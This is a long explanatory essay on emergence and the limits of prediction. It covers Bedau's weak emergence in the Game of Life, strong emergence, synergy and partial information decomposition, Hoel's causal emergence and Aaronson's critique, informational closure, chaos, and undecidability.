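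Some patterns grow forever, such as the *glider gun*, which fires off a new glider at regular intervals. Nobody found a way to tell from the rule whether the R pentomino would also grow forever, so people ran it. It settles at step 1,103 with 116 live cells, which make up eight blocks, six gliders, four blinkers (the alternating rows of three) and seven other small objects that never change. Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* explains that this state is final because everything left is stable, repeats itself, or is a glider that will never hit anything.

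Running the pattern for 1,103 steps shows only what happens in those steps. To show what happens "forever", you also have to argue that blocks never change and that gliders heading away from everything never collide. "Only by simulation" therefore has to mean that the simulation is necessary, even if you also need other reasoning.

Once the gliders have escaped, you can predict where they will be without updating a single cell. After another four million steps, each one will be a million cells further along its diagonal. But you have to know about gliders first. Richard Guy, a mathematician working with Conway, noticed the first one because the R pentomino happened to release it at step 69. Similarly, Anderson's physicists could predict a good deal about ammonia once they knew the molecule's pyramid shape, but they did not get that shape from the laws.

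Simulations can also reveal statistical laws. Bedau asks whether a randomly filled Game of Life board will produce a glider within 100 steps that then survives for at least 12 steps. In one of his examples, a glider was forming by step 26, while in another there was still none at step 115. You generally can't tell from the starting board whether it will produce one. But you can experiment as in any other science, except that you already know the fundamental law. If you run enough boards, you can estimate the fraction that produce a glider and use it to predict what random boards will usually do.

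Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, but he admits that he knows of no proof of this for the R pentomino. Conway proved that Life patterns can act as a general-purpose computer, so no single method can determine, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle. But that doesn't rule out a shortcut for one particular pattern. Bedau thinks his examples have more than enough empirical support without a proof. He is probably right about the R pentomino, but the only evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. Some philosophers try to strengthen the case with computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it. *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) argues that irreducibility does not guarantee emergence either.

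### Strong emergence and downward causation

Bedau called his version "weak" to contrast it with a view the philosopher Timothy O'Connor defended in 1994. On O'Connor's definition, an emergent property of a whole can't change unless something about the parts does. No single part has the property, and it is more than a matter of how the parts are arranged. It also has a direct influence of its own on how the parts behave, which philosophers call *downward causation*.

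One kind of downward causation is harmless. A driver who reached the jam in Nagoya had to brake, so the jam affected the driver, but it did so through the car in front. Once you have described what every car and driver did to the others, the jam has no further influence to account for. Bedau accepts this kind of downward causation. O'Connor's kind would require the jam to make a driver brake in a way that even a complete account of the cars, the drivers and their interactions could not explain.

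The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in brontosaurusrex's blog post *Two concepts of emergence* (2020), defines strong emergence differently. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if you could not deduce it even from the laws of physics and the exact distribution of particles and fields throughout space and time. If such phenomena exist, we need new fundamental laws to explain them. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case.

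The two definitions have different consequences for prediction. Chalmers's does not require downward causation. If consciousness were strongly emergent in his sense but never moved a particle, a physicist with unlimited computing power could predict everything a person would say and do, but could not deduce that the person was conscious. If it were strongly emergent in O'Connor's sense, her predictions of the person's behaviour would be wrong.

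Bedau concedes that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole is supposed to have a power that does not come from combining the powers of its parts, which leaves the source of that power unexplained. He is even more disappointed by how little scientists have done with the idea. As evidence that it was useful, O'Connor cited papers by Michael Polanyi on embryos and Roger Sperry on consciousness. Bedau noticed that recent philosophers all cited these same papers, most of them about twenty-five years old, and concluded that strong emergence had no thriving research programme.

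A good answer to the charge of magic comes from O'Connor's talk *Two Concepts of Emergence*, which suggests treating simple variations on the Game of Life as toy models of our world. For example, dead cells next to a complete glider might need only two live neighbours to come alive. Someone who had learned the rule from patterns without gliders would predict correctly until the first glider appeared, then start making mistakes. Nothing about this world is magical, since it just has one more law than the observer thought, a law about gliders.

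An opponent could rewrite the extra law as a longer rule about cells, and everything would still follow from the parts. But the longer rule would have to describe a glider cell by cell, and you could only discover it by watching gliders. The disagreement is then about whether a law about a particular arrangement of parts counts as a law of the parts, which is partly a matter of definition.

This defence also makes O'Connor's claim empirical. If it is true of our world, atoms in some embryos or brains must behave differently from what known physics implies, and nobody has a confirmed example. The lack of examples is weaker evidence against the claim than it sounds, because nobody can calculate precisely what physics implies for a whole embryo. Bedau has shown that scientists can do without strong emergence. This is a good reason not to build a research programme on it, but it does not show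 that strong emergence is false. He also admits that finding that consciousness is weakly emergent would not immediately solve the philosophical puzzles about it.

In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau tries to give some weakly emergent phenomena more independence from their parts without going as far as O'Connor. He compares a glider gun with a messy pattern that happens to emit six gliders. A full history of the cells explains both streams of gliders. But the gun's stream has a better explanation: guns emit gliders. That explanation would still have held if many of the details had been different. The contrast may only be one of degree, though. The gun's stream survives changes that leave a working gun in place, and one could say something similar about whichever part of the messy pattern produces its gliders.

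### Degrees and patterns

Bedau's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward for cases like the glider. You can work out where a glider will be in four million steps by simulating four steps and multiplying, but it is unclear whether that counts as deriving its position "by simulation". The philosopher Hovda proposed in 2008 that emergence should be a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation you need to derive a fact. On this view the glider's position is barely emergent, while the fate of the R pentomino is much more so. The amount of simulation needed also depends on what other reasoning you may use. If you couldn't generalise from the glider's first four steps, you would have to simulate all four million.

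The definition is also too broad. Most random-looking arrangements of cells are just as hard to derive as gliders. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues against calling patternless noise emergent, since there is nothing in it to explain and nothing you can predict from it. She adds a second condition, that the macrostate must be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a *bitmap*, the list of every cell's state. She takes the idea from Dennett, whose 1991 paper "Real Patterns" argued that a pattern is real if it has a more efficient description than the bitmap.

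Berenstain illustrates this with a 12-by-12 grid in which 28 cells are black. The bitmap takes 144 bits, and she says that listing only the black cells would take 29. That can't be right, because identifying each black cell takes about 7 bits, so the list would be longer than the bitmap. But the grid is still compressible. There are about 2⁹⁹ ways to choose 28 cells out of 144, so you could number these arrangements and identify the right one with about 99 bits, plus a few more to specify that 28 cells are black.

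The same arithmetic shows that the condition is easy to meet. Any board that is mostly empty is compressible, however randomly its live cells are placed, and Life boards tend to become mostly empty. The condition also admits noise that grows from a simple start, because Berenstain measures compressibility by the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. The R pentomino looks messy at step 500, but a short program can produce that pattern by starting with the original five cells and applying the rule 500 times.

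A further and more important requirement, which she adopts from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, is that a real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that you can use it to predict cases you have not yet observed. Gliders easily meet this requirement, unlike noise. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) instead uses an information measure that separates gliders from blank patches of the board.

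Berenstain also defends Bedau against the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who doubts that weak emergence is a feature of the world. Wilson argues that if a macrostate is nothing over and above its microstates, then our inability to derive it quickly is a fact about what we can know. Berenstain replies that a limit on every possible knower is more than a fact about us. She quotes a comparison with irrational numbers, which mathematicians define as numbers that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, though no one takes this to be a fact about human ability. This is a good reply where the limit has been proved, as it has for the square root of 2. There is no such proof for the R pentomino, so Wilson's doubt remains reasonable there.

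### A failed prediction from the rule

In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) claims to have found strong emergence in the Game of Life. This would be remarkable, since everything that happens in Life follows from the rule and the starting board.

He studied the fraction of cells that are alive in the long run. He filled a board of 201 by 201 cells at random, with starting densities from 0% to 100%, and ran each density 30 times for 5,000 steps, for a total of 3,030 runs. For starting densities between about 7% and 70%, the board nearly always ended up with around 2.9% of its cells alive. Below about 3%, the cells tended to die out.

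Schmickl then tried to predict these numbers from the rule without running it. A cell with four or more live neighbours dies or stays dead, while a dead cell with three comes alive. He therefore expected the density to balance at about 3.5 live neighbours out of 8, or 43.75%, which was about fifteen times too high. He also expected life to die out below 25%, but the true threshold was about 3%.

An equation from ecology did much better. It describes a population that dies out below one threshold and otherwise settles at the number its environment can support. Schmickl set these two values at 1,000 and 1,172 live cells to match his simulations, then adjusted the growth rate until the curves fitted. The fitted equation reproduced the final density and the collapse of both very sparse and very crowded boards. He also sketched an intermediate model that divides the board into empty, frozen and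 active regions, but he could not derive seven of its ten parameters from the rule. He concludes that the long-run density should count as strongly emergent.

His calculation from the rule is a poor approximation, and it is possible to see why. It uses only the average number of live neighbours and ignores where the live cells are. A more careful version assumes that each cell is alive with probability p, independently of the others, and works out the chances of every number of neighbours. The expected density one step later is then

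28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

which is exact for the first step from a random board. The density settles where this equals p, at about 37%. That is still almost thirteen times too high, so better arithmetic isn't enough. The mistake is to assume that the cells stay randomly scattered. After the first step they are no longer independent, and they soon gather into blocks, blinkers and gliders with empty space between them.

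Schmickl's own comparisons support this diagnosis. He tried the same rough method on two closely related rules. It predicted 56% for one, where simulations gave 51%, and 31% for the other, where they gave 27%. He concludes that the Game of Life is special. The results also show that the method works when clumping has little effect on the density and fails when the effect is large, as you would expect of an approximation that ignores clumping.

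None of this makes the density strongly emergent in O'Connor's or Chalmers's sense. Each of the 3,030 runs derived a final density from the rule and a starting board, and each cell responded only to itself and its eight neighbours. Schmickl counts the lack of a prediction made without simulation as a sign of strong emergence, but for Bedau it would make the density *weakly* emergent. Even weak emergence would require showing that no better calculation could work, and Schmickl tried only two approaches.

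He also proposes that we presume an emergent property is strong until someone explains it from the parts. By that standard, superconductivity stopped being strongly emergent when physicists explained it in 1957, although nothing about the metals had changed.

He has still shown how badly a plausible calculation can go wrong, even when the rule fits in two lines. The equation from ecology succeeded only because he had already run the simulations. Someone who had never seen the Game of Life run would have had no reason to choose 1,172.

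## How much information is lost when parts are studied separately?

Schmickl's calculation from the rule was far off because it ignored where the live cells were. Information theory can measure this kind of information loss exactly, and the simplest example has two parts.

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If the light is off when both switches are down, it is on when exactly one is up and off when both are up. Logicians call this rule *exclusive-or*.

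Suppose also that each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The light is then on half the time, so you start with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. If you learn only that the bottom switch is up, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, depending on the top switch. You still have 1 bit of uncertainty, so you have gained no information about the light. The same is true if you learn only the top switch's position. But if you learn both positions, you know whether the light is on, so you gain the full bit.

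*Synergy* is information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. Here all of the information is synergy, so someone who studied each switch separately and added up the results would get 0 bits instead of 1. Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate, implies that they could not guess the light correctly more than half the time.

How much information is lost depends on how the part is studied. If you recorded only the bottom switch and the light for a year while other people used the stairs, you would find no correlation and might conclude that the switch did nothing. But if you flipped it yourself while nobody touched the top switch, the light would change every time. So an experiment on one part can reveal the interaction if the experimenter knows what else to hold constant.

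Studying parts in pairs helps with some systems but not others. You could learn how drivers on the Nagoya ring respond to each other by watching two cars. But suppose ten switches control a light that is on when an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of any nine doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, because the tenth can still reverse it.

Reductionists can accept all of this because they count the interactions too. Someone who knows all ten positions and the wiring knows for certain whether the light is on. Synergy measures the information lost by studying each part without the others, so it is not evidence of strong emergence.

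### Why synergy is hard to define

The staircase is an easy case because its information is all synergy. In most systems, the parts also carry some of the same information, which is called *redundancy*. If two reliable friends both tell you how a coin landed, each gives you 1 bit, but together they give you only 1 bit.

An older measure, called interaction information or co-information, equals redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. You add up the information each source gives you alone and subtract the information they give you together. The staircase scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the two friends score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Suppose each friend knows how the coin landed and can also see one of the two switches, and you want to know about both the coin and the light. Each friend alone gives you 1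 bit and together they give you 2, so the score is zero. Two friends who each report a different coin would also score zero, although they have no redundancy or synergy.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating them. Their method, *partial information decomposition*, divides what two sources A and B tell you about an outcome C into four amounts, none of them negative: redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique information U that each source has and the other lacks. These have to satisfy

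I(A; C) = R + U_A

I(B; C) = R + U_B

I(A, B; C) = R + U_A + U_B + S

where I is mutual information. You can calculate the left-hand sides from Shannon's formulas, but that gives you three equations for four unknowns, so you need a further definition to fix one of them.

The staircase needs no further definition, because neither switch alone gives you any information, so none can be redundant or unique. But suppose a light is on only when both switches are up. It is on a quarter of the time, so your uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Each switch alone gives you 0.31 bits, and both together give you all 0.81. If the switches have no redundancy, the synergy is 0.19 bits. If all the information each switch gives alone is redundant, the synergy is 0.50 bits. Both answers satisfy the equations. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) makes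 the general point that, for any number of sources, Williams and Beer's scheme determines which amounts exist but not how large they are.

Williams and Beer therefore also defined redundancy. For each possible outcome, you find the least information that any source provides about it, then average over the outcomes. In the last example this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy.

Their definition gives a strange answer for two independent coin flips when the outcome you want to know is the pair of results. Seeing one coin gives you no information about the other, so the coins shouldn't have any redundancy. But seeing either coin narrows four possible pairs to two, which is 1 bit about every outcome, so the definition counts 1 bit as redundant. It compares how much information the sources provide without checking whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant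 Information* (2012) also argues that the definition fails to capture redundancy properly, and proposes a replacement.

One repair is to add the *identity axiom*, which says that two sources have no more redundancy about their combined results than they have mutual information with each other. For two independent coins, that is zero. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three sources, this rule and Williams and Beer's axioms can't always be satisfied together without making some of the amounts negative.

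The staircase shows why, if we treat the two switches and the light as three sources and the state of all three as the outcome. Any two of them determine the third, so the total uncertainty is only 2 bits. By the identity axiom, no two sources have any redundancy. But each source has 1 bit of redundancy with the other two taken together, because they determine it. These three separate bits exceed the total of 2, so some other amount has to be −1 bit.

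Researchers have since proposed many other definitions. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews them and sets out which desirable properties can hold together. Anyone who reports that a system has 0.5 bits of synergy should therefore say which definition they used. The definitions differ only in how they divide the total, though. Everyone agrees that the two switches together provide 0.81 bits, and a forecaster who can see both switches needs only that total.

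### A summary cannot add information

Someone who has the full microstate might still wonder whether a good summary would make a better forecast possible. The *data-processing inequality* rules this out for an ideal forecaster. If X is the microstate, f(X) is any summary calculated from it, and Y is any fact about the future, then

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is because anyone who has the microstate can calculate the summary, but someone who has only the summary usually can't recover the microstate.

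In the staircase example, the number of switches that are up keeps all the information about whether the light is on, which is 1 bit. It leaves out which switch is up when only one is, but that doesn't affect the light. Recording only whether at least one switch is up keeps 0.31 bits.

Like Shannon's measures, the inequality does not account for how much work a forecast requires, so it is compatible with weak emergence. People with limited time will often predict better from a summary because its information is easier to use, even though it contains no more information.

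### Can the macro level beat the micro level?

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, seemed to find an exception. To measure how strongly a system's present state causes its next one, they used a quantity called *effective information*. To calculate it, you set the system to each of its possible states equally often, let it run for one step, and find the mutual information between the state you chose and the state that follows. You choose the states equally often, much as doctors randomise drug trials, so that the result depends on how the system works and not on which states happen to be common.

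"Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro" (2013) includes an example of a network of four noisy logic gates. The network's effective information, a measure of how reliably and specifically its current state determines its next state, is 1.15 bits when every gate is described separately and 1.55 bits when the gates are grouped into pairs. The paper calls this gain *causal emergence*.

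*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives a simple example of the calculation, using a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to each of those three states with probability ⅓, including the one it is already in. Once in state 4, it stays there.

If you choose each of the four microstates a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so your uncertainty about it is 2 bits. If you know you chose state 4, you also know the next state. If you know you chose one of the other three, you still have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. You choose one of those three states three-quarters of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 1.19 bits. The effective information is the reduction in uncertainty, 2 − 1.19, or about 0.81 bits.

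States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped into a macrostate A, with state 4 as macrostate B. Each macrostate always leads to itself. If you set the system to A half the time and B half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the four-state description.

Hoel explains this gain by comparing the system to a communication channel. A sender chooses the system's current state, and a receiver reads the next one. If the sender uses all four states as separate symbols, the receiver can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart and will make many mistakes. With only two symbols, A and B, the sender can transmit one bit per step without errors. Shannon showed that a channel can carry more information if the sender chooses the inputs well, and Hoel argues that a macro description improves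 the choice in the same way.

Some philosophers argue that if the smallest parts of a system cause everything it does, nothing larger can also be a cause. Hoel and his colleagues accepted that causation happens at only one level, but concluded from their results that it happens at whichever level has the most effective information. In some systems, causation would therefore happen at the macro level instead of the micro level.

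### The same numbers with the same weights

In 2017 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the gain "a normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. His example had eight states and a gain from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, but the objection applies equally to four states.

To choose A and B equally often, you have to choose state 4 half the time and each of the other three states one time in six. At the micro level, you chose each state a quarter of the time. Hoel's comparison therefore changes both the description and how often the experimenter chooses each state. If you keep choosing each state a quarter of the time, A comes up three-quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time, and the macro description scores 0.81 bits. If you instead choose the microstates at the new frequencies, the micro description scores 1 bit.

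| How often you choose states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four microstates | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Here, the two descriptions get the same score whenever they use the same weights. The apparent gain comes from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right, which use different weights. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, which assumes that the probabilities of the macrostates come from those of the microstates.

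One of Hoel's examples from 2016 supports this diagnosis. It has eight states, six of which jump completely at random while the other two never change. The full system scores 0.63 bits, but it scores 1 bit if the experimenter uses only the two unchanging states. Hoel counts this as a macro description because it has fewer states, although no states have been grouped. The score rises only because the experimenter has stopped choosing the random states.

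Hoel replied in the comments under Aaronson's post that keeping the original weights leads to nonsense. To measure how well a light switch controls a bulb, he argued, you try "on" and "off" equally often, rather than favouring whichever position corresponds to more arrangements of atoms. He also said that the data-processing inequality applies to a message that has already arrived, while a macro description changes which messages you send. He still said in *A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) that Aaronson's criticism seemed to reflect a misunderstanding.

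Hoel is right that an experimenter has good reason to try both positions of the light switch equally often, and that effective information is a sensible way to measure the result. But anyone who has the micro description can run the same experiment, since setting the switch to "on" always means putting its atoms into some arrangement. With those weights, the micro description scores at least as well, as the bottom row of the table shows. Hoel's reply therefore justifies the weights, but it doesn't show that the macro description scores higher.

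Aaronson also rejects the assumption that causation happens at only one level. A rock falls because you let go of it, because it is heavier than air, and because spacetime is curved. The best answer depends on who is asking. If he is right about this, the macro level doesn't have to beat the micro level to count as a cause.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critical paper from the California Institute of Technology, raises a different problem, which is that it can be unclear what it means to set a system to a macrostate. This doesn't matter in the four-state system, because states 1, 2 and 3 all behave alike. But suppose state 3 always jumped to state 4 instead. Setting the system to A by using state 3 would then always lead to B next, while using state 1 never would. Hoel's method averages over the three states and gives A a one-in-three chance of leading to B, which is wrong for each of them.

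### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on the assumptions behind effective information. He also gives up the idea that only one level contributes to causation. He now allows that several levels can contribute, and assigns each a share.

A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect doesn't happen without it. Hoel extends these two properties to whole systems. *Determinism* is high when each state leads reliably to one next state, and *specificity* is high when different states lead to different next states. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. His formulas imply that this score equals the old mutual information divided by log₂ n, the largest number of bits that n states could carry.

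The four microstates score 0.81 / 2, or about 0.41, and the two macrostates score 1 / 1 = 1, a total gain of 0.59. Hoel divides this gain up by grouping the states one step at a time. Combining only states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, a gain of 0.17. Adding state 3 to the group raises it by the other 0.42.

This theory still holds after Aaronson's correction. With the original weights, the macro description still scores 0.81 / 1 = 0.81, about twice the micro score. Hoel also cites *Consilience in Causation*, which tested many measures of causation with several ways of weighting the interventions and found cases of causal emergence with every measure.

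Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the remaining gain comes from dividing by 1 instead of 2 to get the macro score. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes this division as a way to compare systems of different sizes, which is reasonable, but it means the score measures how much of a description's capacity is useful rather than how much information it carries.

Hoel's main argument for the new theory uses eight states in two groups of four, where each state jumps only within its own group. Effective information, the old measure, shows no causal emergence here, and Hoel counts this as a failure of that measure. If the jumps within each group are completely random, the eight-state and two-state descriptions both have exactly 1 bit of effective information. The new score still rises from ⅓ for the eight-state description to 1 for the two-state one, because the eight-state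 description makes many distinctions that have no effect on what happens next. That is a good reason to prefer the two-state description, but using it won't improve forecasts.

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the journal version of the theory, Hoel (2026) distinguishes prediction from causation. In theory, you could predict a thermostat's reading from every particle in the room. But he thinks the temperature is a better answer than the particles to the question of what caused the reading, since many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same one. You can accept this and still think that the microstate contains everything there is to know about what the thermostat will do.

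The measures may also be useful for comparing real systems. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study of protein networks in more than 1,800 species, in which Klein and colleagues generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The finding is about which networks have good short descriptions, and it doesn't depend on whether the macro level "beats" the micro level.

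### When ignoring the parts costs nothing

The table of scores contains a more useful result than the disputed gain. In each row the macro description does exactly as well as the micro description, although it leaves out which of states 1, 2 and 3 the system is in. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study when this happens. They call a macro level *informationally closed* when

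I(macro past; macro future) = I(micro past; macro future)

By the data-processing inequality, the left side can never be larger than the right side. When the two are equal, looking at the parts does not improve predictions of the macro level.

The altered system, in which state 3 always jumps to state 4, fails this test. Suppose the four states are equally likely at the start. If you know the exact state, you can predict with certainty whether A or B comes next, which gives you 1 bit of information. If you know only whether the system is in A or B now, you have 0.31 bits about the next step. Ignoring the parts therefore loses 0.69 bits.

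In systems like these, where the next step depends only on the present state, the macro level is closed if all the microstates in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Mathematicians call such a grouping *strongly lumpable*. In the original system, states 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1 of staying in A. In the altered one, states 1 and 2 still do, but state 3 has probability 0, so the grouping is not strongly lumpable.

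Rosas and colleagues compare a closed macro level to software. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the chip are doing, so you can predict and control the program without knowing about the electrons. They define *causal closure* to mean that every difference that matters to the macro level's future is visible at the macro level, and they prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. They add that closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the micro description covers the whole system, and that otherwise it gives just the best guess from the available data.

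Rosas and colleagues also define *computational closure* in terms of models of the system. For any process, grouping together all the histories that lead to the same forecast gives the smallest model that predicts as well as the complete history does. A macro level is computationally closed if its smallest model is a coarse-graining of the micro level's smallest model, so that you could obtain the macro model by simplifying the micro model. They prove that informational closure implies computational closure when each macrostate is a function of the microstate at the same moment.

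A process can be computationally closed without being informationally closed. Imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin and displays the result one step later. If you see only the display, past results don't help you predict the next one, so your smallest model has a single state that always forecasts 50–50. You can get this model by lumping together all the states of any larger one, so the display is computationally closed. But someone who can look inside the machine already knows the next result. Ignoring the parts loses one bit of information about each result, so a forecaster should check for informational closure, not just computational closure.

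A macro level can be informationally closed and still be uninteresting. The number of cars on the Nagoya ring, for example, is closed because it never changes. Hoel similarly objects that closure shows a macro description is valid but not that it contributes anything. Rosas and colleagues partly address this by comparing the smallest models of the closed levels. The smallest model of a level that never changes, or that is pure noise, has only one state, so they can identify that level as trivial.

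The closed levels can also be hard to find. There are 15 ways to group four states, 52 ways to group five, and 115,975 ways to group ten. Some systems can be searched faster than by trying every grouping, but a complete list of the parts and their interactions doesn't show which groupings to use, as Rosas and colleagues point out about deep learning models.

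## What limits do chaos, computation and missing information set on prediction?

Prediction can fail even at the right level of description. Small measurement errors may grow. There may be no general method for answering the question, or none faster than the process itself. Or the available evidence may not determine the outcome. These limits rest on different assumptions, and the claim that some processes can't be predicted faster than they run is still mostly a conjecture.

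### Chaos

Take any number between 0 and 1, such as 0.4719283. At each step, multiply it by ten and drop the digit in front of the decimal point. You get 0.719283, then 0.19283, then 0.9283. Each step moves the digits one place to the left, so nothing here is random.

If you can measure the starting number to only three digits, as 0.471, you know its first digit now and can predict the first digit for the next two steps. At the third step, the first digit is one you never measured, so you have to guess. Each extra digit you measure lets you predict one more step. Systems like this are *chaotic*, which means that a tiny gap between two starting points keeps multiplying, so they soon end up far apart.

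If a small error δ in the starting measurement grows at a rate λ, it reaches δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one you can tolerate, Δ. That happens at about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where λ is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps much less than you might expect. If you measure a thousand times more accurately, you add ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the logarithm, so your forecast lasts longer by 6.9/λ, however accurate you were before. In the example with digits, errors grow tenfold at each step, so λ is ln 10, or about 2.3. A thousandfold improvement therefore gives you three more steps, one for each new digit.

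Moore (1990) argues in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that ordinary chaos is quite simple. His standard case is the horseshoe map, which stretches an area, folds it and lays it back over itself. Physicists find it in damped pendulums and in the beams of particle accelerators. You can label each point that stays in the area with an endless string of 0s and 1s, and each step shifts the string by one place. Predicting t steps ahead takes about t digits of the starting point's string, but once you have them you only need to look up the answer. Long-run statistics are also easy to predict. In the decimal version, each digit comes up a tenth of the time for almost every starting number, so you can predict a long-run average of 0.5 without measuring anything.

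Weather is the best-known chaotic system. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), the accuracy of conventional forecasts gradually decays after about two weeks, although this depends on the weather pattern, what you are forecasting and how you score it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the two-week limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The paper describes the limit as an extrapolation, and nobody has derived it as a theorem.

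Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in large features and then spread to the larger ones. If all errors instead doubled every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that, because small-scale errors grow faster, each improvement in accuracy could gain less time than the one before. If successive improvements gained five days, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, they would never gain more than ten days in total, so the forecast would have a fixed limit however small the measurement errors became.

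*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* describes forecasts of past weather, or "hindcasts", some of which were still skilful after 33 days, well past the two-week limit. Its team used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions so as to reduce the forecast error, which can be calculated only once the actual weather is known. The result is evidence that such starting conditions exist, but nobody has shown how to measure them in time to make a real forecast. There is also some doubt about whether AI weather models are suitable for studying chaos. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the behaviours named in its title are a feature or a bug of accurate AI weather models. If a model damps small errors that the real atmosphere would amplify, the starting conditions that work best in the model may be no closer to the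 true ones than the originals were.

Forecasters can still predict averages despite these limits. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Nagoya on a particular afternoon next July, but July will be warmer than January because that depends on sunlight and hardly at all on today's clouds. Climate projections also concern averages, taken over many years, which depend more on conditions such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air than on the weather at the start. The projections can still be wrong if modellers misjudge those conditions or their effects, but measuring today's weather more accurately would help little.

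### Questions with no general method

The *halting problem* is to find a method that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method.

To see why, suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. You could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong in this case, so no program can be right about halting in every case.

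Mathematicians call a problem like this *undecidable*, meaning that no single method gets every case right. Individual cases can still be solved. One of Moore's examples is a program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. When he wrote in 1990, nobody knew whether it would halt. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so we now know that it won't.

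Moore showed that the same problem can arise with a single moving particle. He described how to arrange flat and parabolic mirrors so that a particle bouncing between them carries out the steps of any computer program. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory, and the particle enters a certain region if and only if the program halts. No general method can therefore determine whether the particle will ever enter that region.

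A chaotic system is hard to predict because measurements of it contain small errors, but no general method could predict the motion of Moore's particle even from its exact starting point. In the example Moore simulated, nearby paths separated more slowly than they do in ordinary chaos.

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, calls such limits "inviolable" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He is right about the theorem, but the particle has unlimited memory only if infinitely many digits of its position affect where it goes, and the slightest vibration of a mirror would scramble all but the first few. Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived", although he thinks three bodies moving under gravity might be about as complex.

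In *More Really is Different*, Gu and colleagues (2008) studied the *Ising model*, a simple model of a magnet made of spins that each point up or down and interact with their neighbours. They mapped computers onto infinite square grids of spins and proved that many large-scale properties of such grids are undecidable, including some that physicists care about. They concluded that nobody can deduce the laws governing those properties from the interactions between the spins, which strengthens Anderson's case against constructionism.

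Anderson called such deductions only "all but impossible". This proof seems to strengthen his case, but it requires an infinite grid. Lloyd (2013), in *Uncomputability and physical law*, likewise says that the Ising model can do everything a computer can, but only in the limit of infinitely many spins. A ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements. Checking them one by one would be hopeless in practice, but it would eventually end, so the grid's properties are decidable.

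The theorem by Gu and colleagues limits what you can derive about an idealised, infinite magnet, and doesn't show that any real magnet is unpredictable. They rightly point out that the laws of large-scale physics often assume an infinite system too. But *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that a phase transition in a real magnet is only a very steep change, and a forecaster only has to predict that change.

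A more famous result concerns the *spectral gap*, the difference in energy between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no general method can determine whether a material has a gap from the interactions between its particles. The proof uses materials designed so that whether they have a gap depends on whether a given program halts. Here too the gap is a property of an infinitely large sample.

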